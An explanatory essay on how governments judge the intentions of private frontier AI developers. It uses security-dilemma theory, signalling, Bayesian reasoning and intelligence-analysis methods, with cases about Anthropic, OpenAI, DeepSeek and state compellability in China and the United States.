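# How governments judge the intentions of private AI developers, and what reassures them

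## The problem of judging a company rather than a state

Frontier developers are the companies and research groups whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. Most are private, and governments that neither own nor direct them have begun to treat some of them as dangers to national security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a growing danger to Chinese infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

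A warning of that kind is a forecast, based on what a model can do, of what somebody might do with it. To make that forecast, Chinese officials have to judge people they cannot question and companies whose offices they cannot enter. American officials have the same trouble with Chinese developers. The result is a threat assessment, a judgement of how likely an actor is to do harm and how much harm it could do.

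### Capability, intention and stakes

Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, gave American military officers a checklist for assessing threats. It covers the other side's intent, its means, the obstacles in its way, and the damage an attack would probably do. Capability is what an actor can do. Intention is what it plans, or would choose, to do with that capability. The stakes are the damage a government expects if an event happens, however likely the event is. If a government sees a one in a hundred chance that a rival will use AI to black out its power grid, and a one in two chance that the rival will use AI to steal trade secrets, it might still sensibly spend more on protecting the grid because a blackout would do more damage.

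Capability is usually easier to judge than intent. In October 1962, photographs from an American spy plane showed Soviet missiles in Cuba, but President Kennedy still needed to know how far Moscow would go, as military scholars put it in a passage from Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*. With AI, even capability is hard to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about how powerful a developer is before they even consider its intentions.

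The purposes are also hard to infer from the product. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a bank can use it to fix its systems, the developer can earn money by selling it to the bank, and an intruder can use it to break in. The model produces the same list of flaws in each case, so the intention that matters may be that of a customer the developer has never met. Days before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its own models. Martin says the report described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and that Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

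### Why a promise proves so little

Observers have to infer intentions from what people say and do. Economists and political scientists have a few terms to describe how far such inferences can go.

A used-car buyer wants to know whether the car is sound, but only the seller knows. That hidden fact is the car's *type*. The type a foreign government cares about is whether a frontier developer, or the state behind it, is benign or hostile. The seller's remark that the car runs beautifully is *cheap talk*, because it is just as easy to say about a wreck. A written promise to pay for every repair in the first year is a *costly signal*, because the seller of a wreck would expect large repair bills. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "costly signal" for statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. Yarhi-Milo's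 *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) also counts acts that permanently use up resources or limit what the actor can do later.

The *commitment problem* is different because it can arise even when people are telling the truth. A builder who takes the whole fee in advance may sincerely promise to come back and finish the roof. But once he has been paid, he can earn more by moving on to the next customer's job, and the homeowner can foresee that. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this one of two main reasons why rational states fight when a settlement would suit them both better. The other is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misstate it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both ideas to a contest for superintelligence and gives commitment the greater weight. A state that expects to be far stronger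 in three years cannot easily make a promise today that will still bind it then.

Costly signals also have limits. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to treat such signals as tricks, or as steps the adversary took for domestic reasons.

### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to be left alone can still frighten each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard explanation that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Bars on the windows of a house alarm only burglars. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Germany could worry about these threats even if British ministers intended none of them.

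Jervis thought that the security dilemma does the most harm when people do not know they are in it. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Someone who reasons this way will take the other side's alarm as evidence that it is planning aggression. If the other side then arms out of fear, the first side sees this as proof of hostility, and the two end up with more conflict than their aims require.

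A peaceful state can show its intentions when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. It can build forts, for example, because neighbours can see that forts hold off an army but cannot be used to attack a foreign capital. The flaw-finding model does not allow this, because the same function serves for both defence and attack, and no inspector could tell a defensive copy from an offensive one by looking at it.

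*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave solely in American hands. Five days later, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) described a Chinese release that rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities, and concern in the US government. Zhou's company sells cybersecurity, so the alarm was also good for its business. Still, these events are a small example of the sequence Jervis described, which does not require anyone to want a fight.

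Fearon objected that the security dilemma explains why states fear each other and arm, but not why they fail to strike a bargain that would spare them both the cost of arming. Explaining that failure requires private information or a commitment problem. States can survive mutual fear if each can find out what the other has and believe what it promises. With AI, companies hold much of the information and make many of the promises.

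### What changes when the object is a company

Fearon noted that the theory treats each state as a single actor with one will. That simplification was always rough, and it fails for AI. CSET observes that private firms lead much of the innovation and may have different motives from the state where they are headquartered. A foreign government may be worried about a ministry's intentions when it is a company that has the capability.

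A developer also has to please several audiences at once. Investors want growth, customers want reliability, staff may refuse certain kinds of work, and the home government wants to hear that the company is on its side. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)*, the major American AI companies thoroughly adopted the language of national security when the federal government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has likewise described AI as a geopolitical race that the United States must lead. Some of this is lobbying, since companies that want lighter rules have good reason to present themselves as instruments of national strength. But their submissions are public, and an analyst in Beijing who reads them has to judge how much of this the companies believe. Stigler recommends asking the same question about heads of government, and suggests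 that Khrushchev may have been addressing the Soviet Politburo when he told Western diplomats in 1956, "We will bury you".

Companies also change quickly. Jervis pointed out that even sincere leaders of states cannot bind their successors, and a company can replace its leader overnight. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week. An analyst who had based a judgement of the company on its chief executive would have had to revise it twice. A new majority investor or the loss of a large customer can change a developer's aims with less publicity.

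AI developers have no embassies and sign no treaties. Their executives communicate with foreign governments through product launches, blog posts, interviews and private visits, and few of them have been trained to notice how those governments will interpret a remark. CSET warns that companies may judge the cost of a signal differently from governments, and that they send some signals unintentionally.

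The most troubling problem in assessing a developer is that the people who built a model may lose control of it, so a foreign government could judge a company's character correctly and still misjudge the threat. Jervis quotes Winston Churchill, who as First Lord of the Admiralty worried that the warships of small countries might join an enemy's line "by purchase, by some diplomatic combination, or by duress". Others can gain control of an AI company or its models in similar ways. A buyer can acquire the company, its own government can compel it, and thieves can steal its models. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, which *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explained alongside the Defense Production Act, a law that lets Washington direct private industry for national defence. On theft, *The Manhattan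 Trap* (2025) holds that perfect security is impossible, since people make mistakes, act on ideology, take bribes and give way to extortion.

### Own firms, allied firms and rival firms

How much of this a government can see, and what it can do about it, depends on whose company it is looking at.

A government sees most of the developers under its own law. It can demand documents, set conditions for public contracts, make rules and punish those who break them. China requires public-facing AI services to pass a government security review and register before launch, Martin notes. Even this much access does not settle what a company intends. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to national security. In July 2026 a federal judge in California appeared unconvinced that the label rested on a credible threat rather than on retaliation for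 the company's public criticism of the Trump administration, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Rationale For Anthropic Risk Label*. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that Anthropic lost its legal challenge in September, and that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments. So within a single year Chen treated Anthropic's model as part of an American danger to China while the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a danger to the United States, and they cannot both have had the same hostile intention in mind.

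A government mostly has to rely on requests when dealing with an ally's developers. It can request test results, trade intelligence with the ally, and set terms for any product that enters its own market, but only the ally can give the company orders. This works well while the alliance is sound. Jervis writes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. Similarly, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned in June 2026 that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. The warning concerned a danger they shared rather than a threat from one another. But an allied government that runs its hospitals or ministries on an American model depends on the goodwill of both Washington and the developer.

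A government sees only what a rival country's developers publish, what their products do, and what its spies learn. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a partial exception because foreign officials can test them at leisure, though the tests reveal nothing about what the developer has kept back. A government cannot order a rival's company to do anything outside its own territory. It can only withhold chips, customers, visas, and access to its market. Governments therefore have the least evidence about the developers they fear most, and the least precise tools for influencing them.

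### The cost of being wrong

A government that overrates the threat may block exports that did little harm, losing the trade and contacts that came with them. It may sabotage a rival's data centres and provoke the same in return. Or it may rush to beat a rival that is not racing. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. Yet Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes a stronger claim, that the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States. If that is right, American haste could create the competitor it was meant to beat, while leaving both countries less time to make the technology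 safe. The demand for a Chinese Mythos suggests that this may already be happening, at least in cybersecurity.

At its worst, this error could lead to war. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state that has fallen behind may come to feel justified in attacking. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, since both leading countries have nuclear weapons and an attack might not stop the other's programme. They do not rule out an attack, because the United States ran a comparable risk over Cuba. Stigler thinks too little was at stake there to justify that risk. Kennedy put the chance of war "between one in three and even", yet the Soviet arsenal later grew from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 and the United States tolerated it. Stigler's argument relies heavily on hindsight, but it does show how large a danger a government will accept based on a guess about intentions.

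Underrating a threat is also dangerous, and the standard example again comes from Jervis. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War that frightened states can look like aggressive ones, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and were unprepared when that proved wrong. The equivalent for AI would be a country that took a rival developer's assurances at face value and left the software in its hospitals, banks and power stations unpatched. The evidence so far doesn't show which mistake is more likely. Since the Five Eyes warning, reports of software vulnerabilities have reached record levels, but Martin found no proportionate rise in attacks, which is consistent with either a false alarm or a short delay before attackers catch up.

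Politics makes it safer for leaders to overrate a threat than to underrate it. No leader wants to explain after an attack why the government had a warning and waited, but nobody gets credit for a war or an arms race that never happened, which Stigler calls a "quiet success". Governments are therefore likely to overrate the threat from rival developers more often than they underrate it, and perhaps to be too lenient with domestic developers whose success they are counting on.

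The harm from either mistake depends on how much a country can absorb. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent calmly because the sea gave it time to act after an enemy's intentions became clear. Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not wait that long, so it meddled in their affairs and alarmed them. A government whose essential systems would survive a bad surprise can keep watching a foreign developer until it has better evidence.

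## How intelligence analysts infer what an AI developer intends

Analysts judge a developer's intentions by collecting evidence of what it does, owns and says, and then asking what sort of developer would be likely to produce that evidence. Much of it is public, because AI companies publish research, sell products, advertise jobs and seek investors. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and spies can sometimes provide further evidence.

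| What analysts can observe | What it shows about capability | What it shows about intention |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and data centres | Roughly how large a model the developer could train, and how many copies it could run | Very little, since the same building can serve shoppers or hackers |
| Hiring | Which skills the developer has or is trying to get | Sometimes an early clue to a new direction |
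| Research papers | Methods that worked some months ago | What the company wants credit for; a sudden silence may reveal more |
| Released models | A minimum, because the developer may have something better | How much trouble it took to prevent misuse |
| Contracts and investors | Income, and access to more compute | Whom the company has to please |
| Leaders' statements | Little, since executives have reasons to exaggerate | Plenty, if they are sincere |
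| Intercepted, leaked or stolen material | Possibly test results and training plans | Possibly the best evidence of all, if it is genuine |

Governments can also collect evidence about a foreign developer from companies in their own country. For a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, to learn how and why American companies were adopting the models.

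Leaked material needs the most checking. In July 2026 a transcript circulated in China of a May meeting between Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and potential investors. Feng (2026) writes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that Liang kept returning to the idea of "restraint", and that DeepSeek did not confirm the document was genuine. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) highlights a different passage, in which Liang says that limited compute keeps Chinese labs from catching up with their American peers. Because Liang was raising money, he had good reason to name a problem that more money would help to solve, so the remark may not be the candid admission of weakness that an American analyst might take it for.

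Outside reporting supports at least one part of the transcript. Five weeks before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This makes it more likely that Liang said it, but he may not have meant it, since investors like a grand goal.

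### Progress that leaves few traces

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states could deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. The threat works only if each side can tell how close the other has come. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither side can judge this reliably.

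Chips, data centres and power supplies are the easiest things for analysts to watch. But a developer can also improve its models by finding a better algorithm, which lets it produce a more capable model in the same building with the same power. Satellite photographs would not show this change.

American observers did not anticipate DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to an account in The Cipher Brief cited by AI Frontiers. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes China's leaders, too, as "seemingly surprised" by their own developers' success.

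American export controls may have made Chinese AI progress even harder for foreigners to track. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese labs have turned to algorithms and clever engineering because they cannot get enough chips (Chan, 2026). One common method saves compute by building a model out of many parts and running only a few of them for each piece of text. If Chan is right, the controls have slowed the progress that foreigners can count and pushed effort into work they may not notice until somebody publishes it.

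Unreleased models are even harder to detect. A finished model is a set of files, and the computers that run it for staff may look the same from outside as those that run it for customers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and foreign governments knew about the model because Anthropic announced it. If a developer kept such a model secret, foreign governments would have nothing to test.

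Secret programmes used to leave clues that a careful reader could notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will remove such clues. Science has always needed people, which gave it "a measure of transparency useful for stability". If AI agents did the research inside one data centre, nobody would have to leave a university or stop publishing. Pruet and colleagues treat this as an open question, which OpenAI is better placed to answer than most governments.

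AI Frontiers also warns that a breakthrough might arrive faster than an agency can collect and interpret the signs of it. Agencies have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some across several sites. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so an attempt to reduce uncertainty can alarm the rival.

The article recommends tracking algorithms, data methods and talent as well as hardware. This is sensible, but those are mostly the things outsiders find hardest to see. Until that changes, analysts may overlook another R1, or see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence.

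### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis addressed which evidence to trust by distinguishing signals from indices. A *signal* is a statement or action whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, and honest and dishonest senders can produce it equally well. An *index* is behaviour that observers believe because they think the actor cannot fake it. For example, a poker player's remark about his cards is a signal, while a tremor in his hands is an index, at least until he learns that the other players are watching for it.

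An index depends on what the observer believes, and that belief can be wrong or out of date. Unlike a costly signal, which is credible because it requires a sacrifice, an index can be credible without one. People trust a player's tremor because they assume he can't control it, even though he gives up nothing by trembling.

A developer's published safety policy is a signal in Jervis's sense. An order for several billion dollars' worth of chips is close to an index of capability, because hardly anyone could afford to place one for show. It is a poor index of intention, because it does not reveal what the chips are for. Better indices of intention might be how a company divides its computing time between projects, or what its engineers write to each other when they don't expect outsiders to read it. A foreign government can usually learn these things only by spying.

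Open-weight models are hard to classify under this scheme. The House Homeland Security Committee treats the free Chinese models as part of a state-backed effort to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Liang, if the transcript is genuine, presented open models and low prices as restraint. Analysts would expect the same releases and prices under either account, so they cannot tell from the releases which one is right.

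Vocabulary is also a weak guide to a developer's intentions. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes two Chinese groups doing what American labs would call recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. MiniMax, a company with a commercial reputation, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the American term, so an analyst who searched Chinese documents for it would have missed both groups. Qian doubts that they were hiding anything, because Chinese researchers have no reason to use the words that Western analysts look for.

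### What agencies count and what leaders remember

Even with good evidence, people notice different parts of it. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) tested several theories about how governments judge an opponent's intentions. In one, observers look at the size and growth rate of the opponent's armed forces. In another, they read its military doctrine to see whether it plans to attack or defend. In a third, they watch for costly behaviour, such as signing an arms treaty or invading a neighbour. Yarhi-Milo's own theory, selective attention, is that the evidence observers rely on depends on who they are.

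She tested these against archives from three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's view of Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence organisations relied heavily on military capabilities, which they had the staff and routines to count, while leaders relied on their existing beliefs and their own impressions, especially from meetings. When the Soviet Union intervened in the Horn of Africa, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw a plan for expansion, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw opportunism.

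Reagan met Gorbachev repeatedly and came to trust him, while American intelligence kept pointing to Soviet forces that were still enormous. Reagan's trust in his personal impression served him well. Neville Chamberlain told his sister after his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 that he thought Hitler would keep his word, and relying on that impression served him very badly. So the cases do not show whether personal impressions or military forces are generally a better guide to intentions.

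The agencies would habitually assess an AI lab by counting its chips, megawatts and test scores. They would tend to underrate a lab like DeepSeek, which got unusual results from modest hardware, and overrate a company building data centres to serve shoppers. They might also treat any growth as a threat, because a lab's capability rises whether it is hostile or just successful.

Leaders would rely on their impressions of the founders they had met, who are mostly from their own country and many of whom are practised at winning over investors. Singer and Sheehan note that after R1, China's leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Communist Party meetings, so some of them now have first-hand impressions of Chinese developers. American officials have far less information about Liang. Feng writes that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. Without a personal impression of him, an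 American president might rely on a general view of Chinese companies, just as the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied relied on general views as well as personal impressions.

### Saying how likely and how sure

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets rules for how American intelligence agencies express such judgements. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in 2007, after the agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and revised it in 2015. It ties ordinary words to ranges of probability: "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99.

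Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the sources and reasoning are. Someone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Someone who has never heard of either candidate in an election might also give each an even chance, but with very low confidence, and one good poll could change that estimate. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. A minister who reads that analysts have "low confidence" that a developer is hostile may conclude that it is probably harmless, when the analysts only meant that their sources were limited.

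Directive 203 also requires analysts to separate what they know from what they assume, and to consider alternative explanations. This matters with AI developers because an agency may have solid evidence about a developer's chips but only press interviews from which to judge its purposes.

### How far one act should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is hostile, and the developer then publishes a safety policy. The analyst estimates that 80 per cent of benign developers would do this, but so would 60 per cent of hostile ones, because it demands little of them. Of 100 such developers, 70 would be benign, and 56 of those would publish a policy. The other 30 would be hostile, and 18 of those would publish one. Hostile developers would therefore make up 18 of the 74 that publish, so the analyst's estimate falls from 30 per cent to about 24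 per cent.

Suppose instead that the developer gives outside inspectors lasting access to its records, and that 80 per cent of benign developers would do so but only 10 per cent of hostile ones. Then 56 benign developers and three hostile ones open their records, so three of the 59, or about 5 per cent, are hostile.

This is Bayes' rule, and it has a compact form in odds:

odds of hostility after the act = odds before × (chance that a hostile developer would do it ÷ chance that a benign one would)

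The odds that the developer is hostile start at 3 to 7. The safety policy multiplies them by three quarters, and the open records multiply them by one eighth. Each multiplier is the share of hostile developers who do something divided by the share of benign developers who do it. Knowing that 80 per cent of benign developers do it therefore shouldn't reassure an analyst who doesn't know how many hostile ones do it too.

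Under Directive 203, 30 per cent and 24 per cent are both "unlikely", so the safety policy would not change the wording of the briefing. It would take about seven independent acts of that strength to bring the estimate down to 5 per cent, and seven pledges drafted by the same public relations office would count as roughly one.

Inaction is also evidence. If the developer refuses to open its records, the analyst should raise the estimated probability that the developer is hostile to about 66 per cent, because 27 of the 30 hostile developers would refuse, as would 14 of the 70 benign ones. An analyst who began at 80 per cent would still be at 33 per cent after the developer opened its records, so two careful people who start with different estimates can see the same act and still disagree.

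Nobody has a list of developers that turned out to be hostile, so the 60 and the 10 are guesses. The exercise is still useful because it makes analysts ask how often a hostile developer would have done the same thing, a step people tend to skip when they have just seen something reassuring or alarming.

### Does Beijing direct a race to general AI?

Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA officer, turned a similar idea into a method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In his analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists the possible explanations, compares all the evidence with each one, and looks for evidence that counts against it. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however much of it there is.

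The method suits a dispute that matters a great deal in Washington, which is whether Chinese developers are pursuing AGI at the state's direction.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation paper, argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AGI and useful applications as parts of one project, which it expects companies such as Alibaba to carry out. This contradicts the common view that China wants useful applications instead of AGI. Johnson cites a 2017 national plan that mentioned general AI models and theory, the Beijing city government's backing of an institute for general AI in 2020, and AGI competitions held by Inner Mongolia and Anhui in 2023. The most recent evidence is the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

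Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke had argued the opposite two weeks earlier in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a large investment in an effort like the Manhattan Project. They thought the government mainly wanted to get AI into use across the economy.

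| Evidence | If the state directs a race to AGI | If companies chose AGI and the state mainly wants adoption |
|---|---|---|
| National plans since 2017 mention general AI | Fits | Fits, because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI |
| Local governments fund AGI institutes and contests | Fits | Fits, because localities compete to attract any favoured industry |
| Leaders seemed surprised by R1 | Hard to explain | Fits |
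| Chinese firms spend far less than American ones | Awkward, though export controls limit what they can buy | Fits |
| The March 2026 Five-Year Plan names AGI as something to explore | Fits, but the wording is mild | Slightly awkward |
| State-backed investors bought into DeepSeek in 2026 | Fits | Fits, because governments like to own part of a success |

Most of Johnson's evidence is in the first two rows, and it does little to distinguish between the explanations. Johnson also reads Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI as a blueprint that assumed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used". If official use of the term and official silence both count as evidence for the project, nothing could count against it.

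Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rely on having found no sign of a giant Chinese AGI project, and that evidence is only as good as their search. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper from June 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged having no view into China's defence sector. There was some interest in AGI there. In January 2025, two authors from China's National Defense University wrote in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, that AGI could transform war and might escape human control. Such interest falls far short of a programme to build it. Failing to find a giant project is also better evidence than failing to find a clever algorithm would be, because a giant project needs chips and power in quantities that foreigners might notice.

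According to Chan's figures, Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, and that the effort that does resemble the Manhattan Project is in semiconductors. The comparison is informative because Beijing can mobilise a whole industry when it wants to, and has done so fairly openly in chips.

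The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 slightly strengthened the evidence for Johnson's view. It calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development" of AGI, and its next sentence treats general-purpose models as something separate. Qian concludes that readers could safely take the Chinese term to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but no longer can. Still, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("pilled" is slang for converted). AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian finds that much of the plan's wording follows phrases that Chinese scientists were already using. If so, the laboratories are influencing the government.

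DeepSeek's funding suggests a growing role for the state, though state investors came late. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, the company's first outside funding round, in May 2026, raised 50 billion yuan, of which Liang put in 40 per cent himself. 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, adds that the national AI investment fund, which paid 1 billion yuan, or about 2 per cent of the total, was the only outside investor to get voting rights. Several powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Company records that surfaced in November list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New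 Fundraiser*.

DeepSeek had built R1 and settled on AGI before any of this money arrived, so the investments are not evidence that the state set the goal. But they give the state more influence over what happens next. How much more depends partly on Chinese law and on what a government can demand of a company whether or not it owns shares.

It is unlikely, in the terms of Directive 203, that Beijing was directing a race to AGI in 2025, and still unlikely, though less so, at the end of 2026. Confidence in that judgement should be moderate at best, because the public record covers companies and spending well but contains little about the armed forces or what a handful of leaders say in private.

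A Chinese analyst could draw up the same table for the United States and would find far more official talk of a race. The Wire China article notes that the desire to keep an AGI lead over China reportedly helped motivate the Biden administration's chip controls. If the analyst read American documents the way Johnson reads Chinese ones, they would conclude that Washington was directing OpenAI and its rivals. Most Americans in the industry would find that conclusion absurd, so they might be cautious about drawing similar conclusions about China.

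Heuer's method ends with a list of developments that would overturn the judgement. For China, the list might include an order that rival Chinese companies pool their chips, a large central budget for training a single model, or leading researchers disappearing from conferences and journals. If several Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, the evidence would be more ambiguous, because American companies already keep theirs closed for commercial reasons.

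## Whether a company's intentions can be separated from its government's

Even a well-intentioned developer is subject to some government's laws. *Compellability* is the extent to which that government can obtain a company's models, data or help, whether or not the company agrees. Where compellability is high, good evidence about the company's character is much less reassuring than it seems.

### How AI gets from a company to its state

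The most ordinary way for a government to get a company's AI is to buy it from a willing seller. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points to the agreements, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily made with the Pentagon in 2025.

Legal compulsion means an order backed by a penalty. A company can comply, challenge the order in court if it has access to one, or accept the penalty.

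Pressure through licences and contracts is vaguer. A developer needs export permits, chips, electricity and often government customers, and the officials who control these things can make their wishes known without ordering anything. Some companies will comply before anyone asks. Analysts often can't distinguish such compliance from a willing sale.

The last route is theft, and governments sometimes steal from their own companies. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad, although Google was already answering the agency's legal demands. Foreign spies and criminals can also steal models, which then end up with people neither the company nor its government chose.

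### What Beijing can demand

Americans who worry about Chinese companies usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. In English translation, Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask them for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation".

Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches. In 2018 a Chinese law firm working for Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, told American regulators that no Chinese law authorised the state to make a company plant back doors in its equipment. The firm could point to the words "in accordance with law", and to Article 8, which tells the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese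 company that refused could not rely on a court to protect it. Clarke's argument is stronger on whether the state can compel a company, since a right that nobody can enforce does not keep a model out of the state's hands. But he is describing what the agencies could do, and their actual requests are secret.

*Military-civil fusion* is Beijing's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes AI as key to the policy. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, private companies have won most of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) contracts to build tools based on DeepSeek's models. Yet The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs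 themselves have been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex.

Both findings can be true because DeepSeek gives its models away, so a contractor can download one and build a military tool on it without telling DeepSeek. An American who finds a DeepSeek model in a PLA system learns something about the PLA but almost nothing about whether Liang Wenfeng wanted it there.

The state also buys shares. Before its recent stake in DeepSeek, it had used small holdings to gain influence over other companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and a board seat. Officials can restrict people as well as companies. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading Chinese AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

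The Cairo Review adds security reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power to the list, and concludes that Beijing has little need to seize a lab formally. It also argues that using these powers too freely has a downside, because frontier labs depend on the freedom to experiment and on talented people who have other options. Officials could quickly take a finished model, but the lab might never build a good successor.

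### What Washington can demand

The American government's mildest way to influence a company is through its spending. It can offer contracts, attach conditions to them, and buy from another company if the first one objects.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further by letting the president require companies to accept contracts and put them ahead of other work when he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. It is much less clear whether the government could also use the Act to make a company supply a model without its usual restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and a developer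 could argue that limits on use are such terms. The government could answer that the Act separately empowers the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities".

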